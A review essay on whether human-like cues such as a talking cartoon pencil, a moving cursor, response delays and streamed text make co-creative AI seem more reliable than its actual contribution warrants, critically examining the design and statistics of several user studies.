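# Human-like traits and perceived reliability in co-creative AI: trust, actual contribution and how to measure the gap

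## What it means to trust a creative AI partner more than its work warrants

A co-creative agent is an AI system that works with a person on a creative product, such as a sketch, a story or a piece of music. People can judge its reliability by the material it adds, by the way it behaves, or by both. In some experiments, people rate an agent with a voice, a face or a habit of apologising as more reliable than one that adds the same material without those traits. In others, they judge the agent mainly by the material.

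Rezwana and Maher (2022), in *Understanding User Perceptions, Collaborative Experience and User Engagement*, compared two versions of software that offers AI sketches as inspiration for design tasks, such as designing a chair for gamers. In one version, the user presses a button and a sketch appears. In the other, a cartoon pencil introduces itself, asks whether the sketch helped, and apologises if it did not. Participants saw the talking pencil as the more reliable partner. Both versions offer the same kinds of sketch, chosen in the same way, so the sketches cannot explain the extra confidence. It is harder to say whether that confidence is a mistake, because the answer depends on some distinctions that people tend to blur when they talk about trusting AI.

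### Partners, tools and generators

Rezwana and Maher sort creative software by purpose. An autonomous generator makes a product independently, a creativity support tool helps a person carry out their own ideas, and a co-creative system works with the user on a shared product. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) reviews 62 papers on co-creative systems and says that the AI and the person must share a goal, contribute actively and adapt to each other. One of its examples is Cobbie, a drawing robot. The user decides when to hand Cobbie the pen and which part of the paper it may draw on, and Cobbie adds an idea meant to push the user's thinking in a new direction. Another is NOISA, a musical system that monitors how engaged an improvising performer is and plays a quiet, fitting melody when engagement drops.

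The line between a support tool and a co-creative system is not sharp. Singh and colleagues class the image generator DALL-E as a support tool, because the user alone supplies the novelty and judges the value. Rezwana and Ford (2025), in *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity*, list it among systems with co-creative abilities. Both are probably right about some users. DALL-E is a tool for someone who requests one picture and stops, but the process is closer to collaboration when the user changes the idea in response to each picture.

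Rezwana and Ford also distinguish what an agent tells its partner from what it adds to the work. Remarking that the user's house is a little out of proportion is communication, while drawing a tree next to the house is contribution. This distinction is important for studying human-like traits because an experimenter who wants to test the effect of talk alone must keep the contribution constant. The two are harder to separate in practice. Singh and colleagues count critiques and suggestions as contributions, and they have some reason to, since a user who fixes the proportions after the remark has a better drawing because of it. A greeting or an apology makes a cleaner test because neither changes the drawing.

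### Cues, anthropomorphism, trust and reliance

A human-like cue is a design feature that resembles a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) lists nineteen such features, including saying "I", claiming to feel sad, having a name or a face, and remembering what the user likes. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human characteristics to the agent, which a cue may or may not produce. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) points out that two people can find the same interface human-like to different degrees, depending for instance on their past experience with chatbots.

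Reani and colleagues conclude that researchers should predict trust from how human an agent seems to users and treat its design as an indirect cause. That is reasonable for a psychological model but less helpful to someone who wants to know what effect adding an apology has. If the users who find an agent most human also trust it most, the design may have caused both, or people who already trust the agent may be more inclined to see it as human. Only randomly assigning users to different designs can separate these explanations.

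Trust is also distinct from reliance. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which with a co-creative agent consists of accepting, editing or rejecting what the agent offers. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to engage it. Similarly, an illustrator may think well of an agent's sketches but use none of them because they want to do the drawing unaided, and a copywriter an hour from deadline may paste in a paragraph they have little confidence in.

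Researchers further divide trust into a cognitive part, which concerns ability and reliability, and an affective part, which grows from warmth and emotional bonds. Liking the cartoon pencil is affective trust, whereas perceived reliability, such as expecting its next sketch to be useful, is part of cognitive trust. Human-like cues raise the concern that people will judge an AI more competent because it seems warm.

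Those judgements can be wrong because perceived reliability is the user's assessment, while actual reliability is a property of the agent. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) makes this distinction for trustworthiness in general. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the field, adds an account by Schlicker and Langer of how the two connect. Users cannot observe an AI system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, which can be any information, human-like or not. Their accuracy depends on how well the cues reflect the system's actual trustworthiness and on how they use those cues. Ten good sketches in a row are strong evidence that the eleventh will be good, but a friendly introduction is weak evidence because a designer can add one to any system, good or bad.

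### Calibration

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability with a graph. The horizontal axis is what the automation can do, the vertical axis is how much the person trusts it, and trust is calibrated along the diagonal, where the two match. Trust above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to misuse the system, and trust below it is distrust, which leads them to neglect a system that would have helped. In their example of overtrust, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of distrust, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefits the mills might have had.

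Calibration concerns the level of trust. Lee and See add *resolution*, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and *specificity*, which is how finely it distinguishes between a system's functions or changes in its performance over time. Resolution is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. A novelist with high functional specificity might trust an agent's dialogue but distrust its plots, and one with high temporal specificity would notice that the agent wrote the opening chapters well but has since got worse.

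A user who trusts a creative partner more than its work warrants is above Lee and See's diagonal, the line where trust matches capability. This may lead to overreliance, which is accepting a contribution that the user would have done better to change or throw out.

### Why small cues draw social responses

The usual explanation for the appeal of a talking pencil is an idea from the 1990s known as "computers are social actors". Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran a long series of experiments in which computer users treated machines much as they would treat people. Nass and Moon (2000) argued in *Machines and Mindlessness* that people do this mindlessly, applying social rules and expectations without thinking about whether they fit. The proposed evolutionary reason is that for most of human history anything that showed rich social behaviour was alive, and usually human, so the reaction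 became automatic.

On this account, a person need not believe that the computer is human-like. Its proponents distinguished it from anthropomorphism, which they considered a conscious belief that takes effort to sustain. A designer could therefore insist that the pencil is only software and still judge it more leniently after it apologizes. If that is right, questionnaires about how human an agent seems will miss part of the effect.

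The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer tutored students, tested them and praised its own teaching, and then the students rated it, either on that machine or on an identical one in another room. The ratings averaged 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the different one, with about ten students in each group. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the procedure with 132 participants, and the ratings averaged 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop once it is familiar. Heyselaar also notes that people today may assume all computers share data through the cloud, and so may have been polite in both rooms. The averages do not rule this out, since both are close to the same-computer average in the original study.

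A desktop computer that avoids the word "I" is very different from a current chatbot. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but suggests that the social-actors account should hold for chatbots, because they are newer and give richer social cues. This is still an expectation rather than a result. Gabriel and colleagues describe a more moderate view from later research, in which people behave more or less socially depending on the cues a particular technology gives.

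*Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* (Lombard and Xu, 2021) ranks human-like cues by how strongly they draw a social response. A face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a human or animal shape are primary cues, and any one of them should be enough to draw a response. Language, motion and a machine-sounding voice are secondary cues, which work less dependably. By this ranking, we can infer little about an agent that only types from findings about one with an expressive face.

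### Why creative work makes calibration hard

The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could have compared the ship's position with its planned route, but a person co-writing a poem has no such check. Singh and colleagues describe creative problems as vague at first, with goals that shift during the work, so the standard for judging a contribution may not exist until after the contribution arrives. *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025) describes a design workshop in which an image generator gave two participants a broken moon that nothing in their prompts had described. They were surprised, liked it, and put the picture in their final submission. The output was an error if judged against their instructions, but a success if judged as part of the finished piece.

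People trust a creative AI partner for different things than they trust a predictive model. Users of a house-price model want accurate predictions, whereas authors want original ideas that also fit their intention, according to *I am not thinking anymore, just following the path* (2025). Originality can conflict with fitting the author's intention.

Quality is also partly a matter of taste. In *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* (2026), 62 people thought up unusual uses for objects in four-minute sessions, once with a human partner, once with the language model GPT-4 and once while reading a fixed list of ideas. After each session they picked out the best uses, and crowd workers rated how creative those were. Averaged ratings are a sensible measure, and probably the best available for a task like this, but they reflect what strangers like, so a participant who loved an idea that the raters found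 dull has not clearly misjudged it.

The partners' contributions also blend. A use that someone picks after four minutes of chat may have started as the partner's remark, changed in the reply and ended up as an idea neither of them originally had. Rezwana and Maher cite an argument by Antonios Liapis and colleagues that creativity emerging from such an exchange belongs to neither the human nor the computer alone. A good final design is therefore poor evidence of the agent's quality.

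A task without an answer key seems to leave users more room to mistake an AI's manner for substance. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (Liao and Sundar, 2022) draws on psychological theories in which people who lack the motivation or ability to examine content closely rely on rules of thumb triggered by surface features. Without an answer key, even capable users partly lack that ability. Participants' remarks in *CRiDiT* (2026), a study of trust in AI on tasks that included legal and financial ones, offer some support. Structure, clarity and tone affected how reliable the AI seemed even when its content was correct, and people accepted incomplete answers on open-ended tasks but rejected inaccuracy where the criteria were clear.

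But creative work is easier to judge than a ship's navigation, because the user sees the whole contribution at once and can decide immediately whether to keep it. Users don't need to understand how an agent works to see that its sketch of a wheelchair doesn't help with a gaming chair. Some parts of a contribution can also be counted regardless of taste, such as how many ideas the agent offered and how many were repeats. So it is quite possible that people judge the sketch without being swayed by the agent's apology, but experiments are needed to show whether they do.

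### Two readings of "regardless of actual contribution"

The claim that people trust human-like agents regardless of what the agents contribute can mean that human-like cues raise ratings when the contribution is held equal (the weak reading) or that ratings don't depend on the contribution (the strong reading). The numbers below, invented to show the difference, are average ratings of perceived reliability for four agents on a scale from 1 to 7.

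| Invented ratings | Plain, poor work | Plain, good work | Human-like, poor work | Human-like, good work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reading | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Strong reading | 3 | 3.1 | 5 | 5.1 |

In the weak row, human-like cues add one point and good work adds two, so users still rate a plain agent that does good work (5) above a charming one that does poor work (4). In the strong row, the cues add two points and good work adds a tenth of a point, so users rate the charming agent with poor work (5) above the plain agent with good work (3.1). In Lee and See's terms, the strong row shows very poor resolution, because a large change in capability barely changes trust.

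Suppose an experimenter tests only agents that do good work. The weak row predicts 5 for the plain agent and 6 for the human-like one, and the strong row predicts 3.1 and 5.1. The human-like agent scores higher in both rows, so a study that never varies contribution can support only the weak reading, however large the gap it finds.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment in which fifty-six students ranked items by their value for survival in a desert, exchanged views with a computer, and ranked the items again. Some students were told beforehand that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer. They rated the computer's information as better and moved their rankings closer to its suggestions, although everyone received identical information. Calling student and computer the "blue team" had no effect, so not every social framing works. This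 is good evidence that a sense of partnership raises both ratings and reliance. It does not show whether the students would have noticed bad advice, because the experimenters did not vary the quality of the advice.

Liao and Sundar report a test, proposed by Jacovi and colleagues, that addresses the missing part. Researchers change how trustworthy the system is and measure whether, and how much, users' trust changes with it. For a creative agent, this means preparing contributions of known quality. *Two-player Alternate Uses Test* shows that this is feasible, since its reading sessions used lists that raters had already scored, some highly creative and some not. A study that presented both good and poor material in both plain and human-like forms would fill all four columns of the table.

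If human-like cues raise trust in an agent by one point, the increase is overtrust only if users' rating of the same agent without those cues was already about right. If they had been underrating it, the increase would bring their trust closer to what its work warrants. To tell which happened, researchers need to measure the worth of the agent's work on a scale comparable with the trust ratings. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research from two AI ethics conferences, found that the field still lacks concrete measures for matching actual trustworthiness to perceived trustworthiness, even for systems whose output is far easier to check than a sketching partner's.

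## Comparing a talking and a silent sketching partner

Rezwana and Maher's experiment with Creative PenPal, the software with the cartoon pencil, is the most direct source for the claim that human-like traits make a creative AI seem more reliable. They had 38 people use a talking and a silent version, which they considered equally capable, and concluded that the way an AI communicates affects how much people trust and rely on it. The experiment shows fairly well that most participants preferred the talking version and felt more as if they were working with someone. It provides weaker evidence that the talking version seemed more reliable, and no evidence about how much people relied on either version.

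### How the experiment worked

The participants were 19 men and 19 women with an average age of 26. Most had little or no drawing skill, and only one was an expert. They designed a futuristic shopping cart for the elderly and a chair for gamers, with instructions to include at least three of the AI's inspirations in each design. Half used the silent version first, and the other half used the talking version first. Everyone filled in a questionnaire after each task, and the researchers interviewed them about both versions at the end.

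Both versions only simulated an AI. Rezwana and Maher collected sketches for each task and sorted them into typical examples of the object, things that might look like the user's drawing, and things related to the object in meaning, such as headphones for the gaming chair. When a participant asked for a typical or related object, the software picked one at random. When a participant asked for a similar-looking object, a hidden person watching the drawing over a shared screen chose the closest match from a folder of 25 sketches. This is called a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person does work that participants believe an AI is doing. The same person chose the sketches in every session and could presumably see which version was on the screen. They could have unconsciously favoured one version, though having only 25 sketches to choose from limited this.

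The silent version has three buttons, one for each kind of sketch. The talking version keeps those choices and adds the pencil, which speaks and shows the same words as text. Its voice is a human recording put through a robot filter. An animation makes the pencil look as if it is drawing the sketch. If the participant likes the result, the pencil looks happy and says it is glad. If not, it looks sad, apologises, promises not to show that sketch again and suggests asking for a more specific kind. When the participant finishes, it says "Well done! You did a great job!" regardless of what they have drawn.

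### What people scored and what they said

The questionnaire was the Creativity Support Index, which covers six aspects of a creative system, including enjoyment and exploration, and gives a total out of 100. The table shows the average scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference in scores at least as large as the one observed if the versions did not really differ.

| Measure | Talking | Silent | p-value |
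|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Support Index (out of 100) | 80.9 | 73.1 | 0.021 |
| Collaboration (out of 20) | 14.7 | 11.4 | 0.002 |
| "Good communication" with the AI (out of 10) | 8.26 | 6.34 | below 0.001 |
| Like a partner rather than a tool (out of 10) | 6.42 | 5.03 | 0.023 |

The total scores differ by about half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. Applying a test for two separate groups of people to the published averages and standard deviations reproduces these p-values. But the same people used both versions, so a paired test would have been more suitable. It would probably have given stronger evidence, as long as people who scored one version generously tended to do the same with the other. So there is little reason to doubt that participants rated the talking version higher.

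It is less clear what the participants were rating. The talking version averaged higher on all six aspects, but only the difference in collaboration was significant. Rezwana and Maher had rewritten the two collaboration statements to suit work with an AI, so that one is about communication and the other about feeling like a partner. The talking version was almost certain to score higher on communication than the silent one. The partner statement is more informative, and the talking version scored only a little above the middle of the scale on it.

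The claim that people were more engaged is based on the interviews. In a companion paper about the same 38 people, *Identifying Ethical Issues in AI Partners in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Rezwana and Maher (2022) acknowledge that the survey found no significant difference in engagement.

In the interviews, 26 people preferred the talking version, 11 preferred the silent one and one had no preference. Thirty said collaborating with the talking version was better because it seemed more like a partner. Asked why, 24 mentioned that it talked to them, 11 that it asked for feedback and five the avatar. Of the 11 who preferred the silent version, nine liked it because clicking buttons was faster, although they still found the talking one more engaging and more like a partner.

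Greater reliability and intelligence were also interview themes, but the questionnaire had no item on either. Rezwana and Maher don't say how many people found the talking version more reliable, and none of the participants they quote uses that word. Their main example is a participant who said that it "kind of guided me to what I wanted to draw" and that they reached a conclusion quicker. Another called it reassuring because it had promised not to show the same sketch twice. These remarks suggest some confidence in the agent, but they are at least as much about its usefulness, and we can't tell from them how large the effect was.

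Another possible explanation, suggested by the remarks about intelligence, is that some participants were comparing an assistant with a search box, rather than a more human-like agent with a less human-like one. The researchers had told everyone that they were working with an AI, but one participant said of the silent version that they "almost didn't even realize it was an AI", and six compared it to a Google image search without being asked. If so, a line of impersonal text explaining how the software chose each sketch might have closed part of the gap.

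### Did the talking cause the difference?

Rezwana and Maher argue that talking made the AI seem more reliable, because its ability was the same in both versions. They deliberately used no working AI so that performance could not vary. This is a sensible design, and much better than comparing two commercial products that differ in both manner and quality. The participants' explanations also support the argument, since most mentioned the talking. Rezwana and Maher also cite earlier research in which a digital assistant with a body and social behaviour inspired more confidence than one that only conversed.

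However, only the talking version let people reject a sketch and promised that it would not come back. If software picked at random from 25 sketches without tracking which ones it had shown, six requests would produce at least one repeat almost half the time. If the pencil did exclude rejected sketches, this was a real improvement, and the participant who found it reassuring was right to. If it didn't, that participant was misled by a false statement about what the software could do, not by the pencil's friendliness. A silent version with a reject button could have offered the same function.

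The conversation after a rejection may also have helped, because the pencil suggested a more specific request, which steered people towards a kind of sketch they might find more useful. One participant believed that the pencil changed its images in response to their feedback, which is partly true if the feedback led them to choose a different category. The promise never to show a rejected sketch again may have been a drawback, because it rules out going back to earlier sketches. Four people wanted to do this because they had seen the value of some sketches only after they were gone.

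Each version also seems to have had its own design task throughout. Rezwana and Maher describe the silent version with the gaming chair and the talking version with the shopping cart, and their list of limitations refers to "the exact design tasks chosen for each prototype". One participant who praised the talking version mentioned drawing a shopping cart. If so, the 27 people who said they were satisfied with the design they made with the talking version may have been satisfied partly because they enjoyed designing a cart. Changing the order of the versions would not help, because the task would move with the version.

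It would also mean that participants saw different sketches in the two versions, since each task had its own collection. Matching the kinds of sketch would then not rule out the sketches as an explanation. The paper reports that pilot studies found no significant influence of the choice of object, but it gives no figures, and a small pilot can easily miss a moderate effect. Having half the participants design the chair with the pencil and the other half design the cart with it would have separated the effect of the object from the effect of the version.

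Even if the pencil did cause the whole difference, we can't tell from the experiment which part of it was responsible, because the voice, text, avatar, apologies and requests for feedback all came together. The interview counts suggest that the talking mattered most, but on the social-actors account people respond to such cues without thinking, so they may not know what swayed them. The closing praise may also have contributed, because participants heard it just before they filled in the questionnaire. Some features seem to have worked against the pencil, so the overall score may combine helpful and harmful effects. One person found its voice creepy, and others disliked the repeated phrases or wanted it to ask for feedback less often.

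Each participant also used both versions in one session, so it must have been fairly obvious that the researchers were interested in the talking. Some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or rated the silent version lower because it seemed bare next to the talking one. Comparing only the first version each person used would reduce these problems, but it would leave just 19 people in each group.

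Rezwana and Maher write that communication style influences how users "trust and rely on" a creative partner, but they report no measure of reliance, such as how many sketches people used, changed or ignored. Such figures would have been hard to interpret anyway, because participants had to include at least three sketches even if they disliked them all. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the sketches. Their result can therefore support only the weaker claim that human-like cues raise ratings when the contribution is equal. A study of overreliance would need some sketches that people ought to reject.

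Some of the extra confidence may have been deserved. One participant reported paying more attention to the talking version and thought that this made the design a little better. If that is right, the pencil helped by keeping the person interested rather than by supplying better sketches. The study includes no independent ratings of the finished designs, so people's belief that they did better work with the pencil remains untested.

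The authors call their findings preliminary. In the companion paper, they worry about perceived reliability that comes "only through interface design", and they ask whether the effect would remain if users knew that both versions had the same ability. Testing this would be easy and useful. Telling users should remove much of the difference if they treat talking as a sign of more advanced technology, but much of it should persist if their response is automatic, as the social-actors account holds.

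### What later papers add

Several later works discuss the finding but add no new comparison. The companion paper uses it to argue for research on ethics, and proposes asking people to respond to fictional stories about future AI partners. Rezwana's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Towards Designing Engaging and Ethical Human-Centered AI Partners for Human-AI Co-Creativity*, devotes a chapter to the experiment and repeats the concern that an AI partner's interface can make it seem reliable.

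In 2025, Rezwana and Ford largely omitted these caveats, writing that the experiment "showed" that communication from the AI improves engagement, collaborative experience and users' perception of the AI. They cite it in presenting a framework for designing such communication, which they built from 107 papers. Their new data come from two focus groups that discussed the framework and what people want from AI communication. These discussions can help designers decide what an agent should say, but they don't test whether saying it makes the agent seem more reliable.

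*Improving User Experience with FAICO* (Rezwana and Ford, 2025), a shorter paper on the same framework, cites the experiment in a similar way. Drawing on other research, it also warns that excessive trust can lead to overreliance, and that human-like behaviour such as hesitation in a chatbot's replies can make this worse. So these papers and the dissertation, all written by Rezwana alone or with co-authors, still rely on one experiment with 38 people for evidence about the effect of a talking creative partner.

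The 2025 systematic review by Singh and colleagues offers little independent support. They state that seeing the AI as a socially present collaborator has been shown to increase trust, and they advise designers to encourage this perception, for instance by adding pauses that suggest thought. Their only source for the statement about trust is Maeda and Quan-Haase (2024), *When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial*, a conceptual paper about chatbots that is not among the 62 papers they reviewed. They do not cite the PenPal experiment.

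Maeda and Quan-Haase draw on research into parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with celebrities or fictional characters. They describe their work as an exploratory search for theoretical connections and offer a framework for later studies to test. They use "trust" to mean affective trust, not confidence in a system's competence. They also worry about what the review recommends, because a friendly chatbot can win "unearned trust" and make fallible information seem trustworthy. This makes their paper odd support for the review's design advice. Singh and colleagues do caution designers to test human-like features in pilot studies and to avoid names or identities that raise unrealistic expectations.

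The results of the studies they reviewed are more mixed than their statement about trust suggests. In two of the studies, half the participants saw the agent as a teammate. In another, a robot sometimes reversed people's design ideas without explanation, which participants found dismissive. A different robot seemed rude because it interrupted people or failed to respond. Apparently, seeing a machine as social can lead people to judge it more harshly when it behaves badly.

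Human-like behaviour can also make expectations more accurate. In one of the reviewed studies, a writing agent introduced itself, which gave most participants realistic expectations and made them more forgiving of its mistakes. PenPal's greeting may have worked differently because the pencil only offers to inspire people, whereas a greeting that explains what an agent can do helps them judge how much to trust it.

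### Looking for a test with a working AI

Nobody appears to have repeated the PenPal comparison with a working generative model. The closest study in Singh and colleagues' review is about Cobbie, a drawing robot that generates its own sketches. Its designers compared it with a system without a body on the same task and found the robot more engaging and better at stimulating people from different perspectives. This supports the view that physical presence changes the experience of sketching with an AI. But engagement is not the same as perceived reliability, and a robot that moves and draws on paper differs from software on a screen in much more than its resemblance to a person.

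Rezwana's dissertation also includes a survey on two working systems: ChatGPT, which holds a conversation, and the image generator Stable Diffusion, which takes instructions. The questions include whether each could substitute for a human and which metaphor suits it. ChatGPT mainly writes and Stable Diffusion makes pictures, so a difference in how people see them could come from the type of work as easily as from the conversation.

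The technology for a closer test now exists. *An Embodied Companion for Visual Storytelling* (2026) presents a robot that draws in response to speech and converses with the user. In an experiment that varied the examples given to the model, it could apply a drawing style to new subjects when it had both finished sketches and the methods for making them. This experiment tested drawing ability. To test trust, a study would keep the drawing the same and switch the conversation off for half the users.

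A fair comparison would be hard because people who can talk to an agent will probably tell it more about what they want, and a working model could use this to draw something better. The talking version would then deserve a higher rating. Researchers could avoid this problem by generating the sketches in advance and showing the same ones to both groups, though this would make the study less realistic.

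## Experiments that make the AI appear to work harder

PenPal's animated pencil appeared to draw sketches that already existed. Other researchers have studied this kind of apparent effort without PenPal's voice and apologies. They delay an answer, display text letter by letter or let people watch a machine draw, while keeping the underlying work the same or similar. Participants rated different things, including the value of a service, the quality of a text and the creativity of a drawing, and only some rated trust or dependability. A rise in one rating is not evidence of a rise in another, because people can find a text more thoughtful without trusting it more.

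### The labour illusion

The idea comes from research on ordinary websites. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) ran five experiments with simulated travel and dating sites. People sometimes preferred a site that made them wait to one that returned identical results instantly, as long as the slower site showed signs of working for them, such as a list of the airlines it was searching. Buell and Norton called this the labour illusion. They measured how much people valued the service, which is different from trusting its results.

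The display of searching mattered more than the length of the wait or the amount of searching. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of chatbots, describes two earlier findings that show this. When waits for a fare-search service ranged from 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more with the display at every wait length, but they tended to value it less as the wait grew. They did not value it more when it actually searched more sites, although a display of searching could be reasonable evidence that a list of fares is complete.

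The service itself is harder to keep constant outside the laboratory. Buell, Kim and Tsay (2017) report in *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* that customers rated quality 22.2% higher when they and food-service workers could see each other. But service times also fell by 19.2%, and workers who could see their customers felt more appreciated and more willing to make an effort, so some of the higher rating was probably deserved. Software doesn't try harder when someone is watching, so this part of the benefit would not carry over to an AI partner.

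People may not credit a computer for effort. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people rated a poem or painting more highly when told that it took longer to make. They also cite a study by Emir Efendić and colleagues in which people judged slow predictions from algorithms to be less accurate, apparently because they thought prediction should be easy for a computer. In creative work with an AI, apparent effort could raise or lower people's ratings, depending on whether they think writing or drawing should be easy for a computer.

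### A writing partner with its own cursor

A list of airlines makes a website look busy but not human. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, gave a writing assistant signs of effort that do resemble a person's. In their text editor, the language model GPT-4o suggests new wording and adds comments in the margin. The editor has three versions:

- On request: the writer presses a button and the suggestions appear.
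- Unprompted: suggestions pop up while the person is writing.
- Unprompted with a cursor: the AI's own cursor moves to a passage, highlights it and types the suggestion one character at a time. Between suggestions it drifts through the text and fidgets, as if reading.

To make the timing and movement convincing, the researchers first observed eight colleagues acting as human editors.

Forty-eight people, 16 per version, then wrote a short opinion piece about how smartphones affect daily life. They filled in two questionnaires, one about the AI as a partner in dialogue and one about it as a social agent. Afterwards they tried the other two versions on shorter pieces, and the researchers interviewed them about each version.

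| Average score | On request | Unprompted | Unprompted with cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner questionnaire, total | 76.3 | 64.7 | 77.4 |
| Competence and dependability | 44.4 | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| Human-likeness in communication | 19.5 | 15.5 | 20.0 |
| Flexibility | 12.4 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| Social-agent questionnaire | −4.4 | −12.1 | 1.9 |

The competence and dependability score comes closest to measuring perceived reliability, although it also reflects how well the agent communicates. The social-agent score combines trust with other qualities, such as engagement and acceptance.

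The most human-like version did no better than the most machine-like one, and their partner totals differed by about one point (p = 0.91). The unprompted version without a cursor scored about 12 points below the version on request (p = 0.01) and about 13 below the version with the cursor (p = 0.05). It also had the lowest average for dependability, but did not differ significantly from either of those versions on that measure.

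Yin and colleagues attribute the dip to unmet social expectations. An agent that joins in without being asked behaves like a human co-writer, so people expect it to communicate like one. If its suggestions just pop up, people are interrupted as they would be by a human co-writer but get little of the mutual understanding. The cursor helps by showing where the agent is and what it is about to do. They note that people generally described the unprompted version as more human than the on-request version, yet it scored lower for human-likeness in communication.

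There are simpler explanations for this mismatch. Participants filled in the questionnaires after using only one version, but compared versions in the interviews after trying others. People may also give an assistant that keeps interrupting them lower ratings on everything, including human-likeness. Participants did complain that unprompted suggestions distracted them or proposed what they were about to write anyway.

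That last complaint also means some of the lower rating may have been deserved. All three versions offered the same kinds of suggestion, but the unprompted versions responded to half-finished text, which probably made some of their suggestions worse. Yin and colleagues do not report how many suggestions people accepted in each version, so we can learn little about reliance from the experiment.

The cursor may have helped because it was informative, not because it was human-like. One participant liked knowing which section the AI was changing, so that they could keep writing in another. It would be useful to test a coloured bar beside the paragraph, which would give the same information without resembling a person. The cursor was also partly misleading. It did go to the passages the AI was about to change, but its reading movements were partly random, and the researchers had adjusted the rules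 behind them until the movements looked natural. A participant who valued seeing "where the AI is checking" was therefore learning less from the cursor than they thought.

In the interviews, people also described feeling watched. One was reluctant to write down unpolished thoughts, and another felt that the AI's cursor was chasing theirs and that they had to type faster. This discomfort could make the writing worse even if people thought well of the agent. But one participant was more receptive to suggestions that the agent seemed to have put effort into, and felt a bit angry at the idea of receiving edits that took none. This resembles the labour illusion, though it is only one person's remark.

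With 16 people in each group, a p-value of 0.91 doesn't show that the most human-like and most machine-like versions are equally good. The published averages and standard deviations are compatible with a true difference of anything from about 11 points in favour of the on-request version to about 13 in favour of the cursor version. The two PenPal versions differed by about half a standard deviation, a difference that groups of 16 would detect less than a third of the time.

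The dip is also uncertain. Yin and colleagues ran 15 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only two had p-values below 0.05. Both compared the on-request version with the unprompted version without a cursor, so the evidence that the cursor restored the ratings is even weaker. They call their findings exploratory and rely mainly on the interviews, but still advise designers to make an agent's behaviour either fully human-like or fully machine-like. These scores are weak support for that advice. They also didn't build a version in which a cursor types suggestions on request, so we don't know whether the cursor helps only when suggestions arrive unprompted.

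### Waiting for the first word

The cursor both displayed work and slowed the suggestions down. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested delay with almost no display. In the study, 240 people used GPT-4o in a chat window that showed only a pulsing cursor for 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word appeared. About half did creative tasks, such as inventing a slogan or writing the missing middle of an article. The others did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was thinking of becoming an artist.

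People rated the answers on several qualities from 1 to 7. Thoughtfulness averaged 5.76 for answers that arrived after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. Usefulness was higher after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). Trust in the information, rated separately, did not differ significantly between the delays. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a medium-sized effect on trust, but it could easily have missed a small one.

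Behaviour did not change detectably either. People sent similar numbers of prompts and copied and pasted about as often whatever the delay. These are only rough measures of reliance, because people can copy a paragraph and then rewrite it, and the logs don't show whether they kept text they should have rejected.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Others suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. In this experiment, the software caused the delay by holding back text that the model had already started to produce. Interpreting a pause as thought is still reasonable, because some models take longer when they reason more, and this can improve their answers. If designers add artificial pauses, users can learn less from the pauses that reflect real work.

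Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately slow a writing assistant's responses, but they recognise that this could deceive users, who cannot easily check how long the processing took. They recommend explaining the pacing or letting users control it. As with PenPal, it would be useful to test how much of the effect remains after such an explanation.

### Text that unfolds on the screen

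Chen and colleagues studied the display and delay of AI answers in real use on compar:IA, a French government website. Visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and can vote for the better answer. New answers are streamed, meaning the text appears as the model writes it. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer from the same model to the same question, and whether it did so was random. The developers had intended replays to look like streaming, but the way the server ran cut the pauses short, so a typical replay took 0.3 seconds.

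The researchers could compare votes on the same 265 stored texts shown both streamed and all at once. On average, a text won 57% of its votes, excluding ties, when streamed and 29% when instant. Voters also described the instant versions as superficial or incorrect more often.

These measure preference and stated quality, not trust. The "incorrect" label is the closest to a judgement of reliability, but voters chose it along with their vote, so they may have used it to justify a preference they already had. Many of the questions were also short and factual, such as "What is the capital of France?", which is very different from developing a story with a partner.

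Longer waits did not detectably improve an answer's chance of winning. Busy servers slowed some streamed answers for reasons unrelated to their content, so the researchers could estimate the effect of time separately. Doubling the time an answer took had an effect on its chance of winning somewhere between a loss of 5.4 percentage points and a gain of 1.4. It also made visitors about 1.3 points less likely to ask a second question, from a base of 23%. As on the travel sites, seeing something happen mattered more than waiting. This doesn't contradict Tan and colleagues, who delayed the first word and then streamed the text at a fixed pace, whereas busy servers slowed the whole process.

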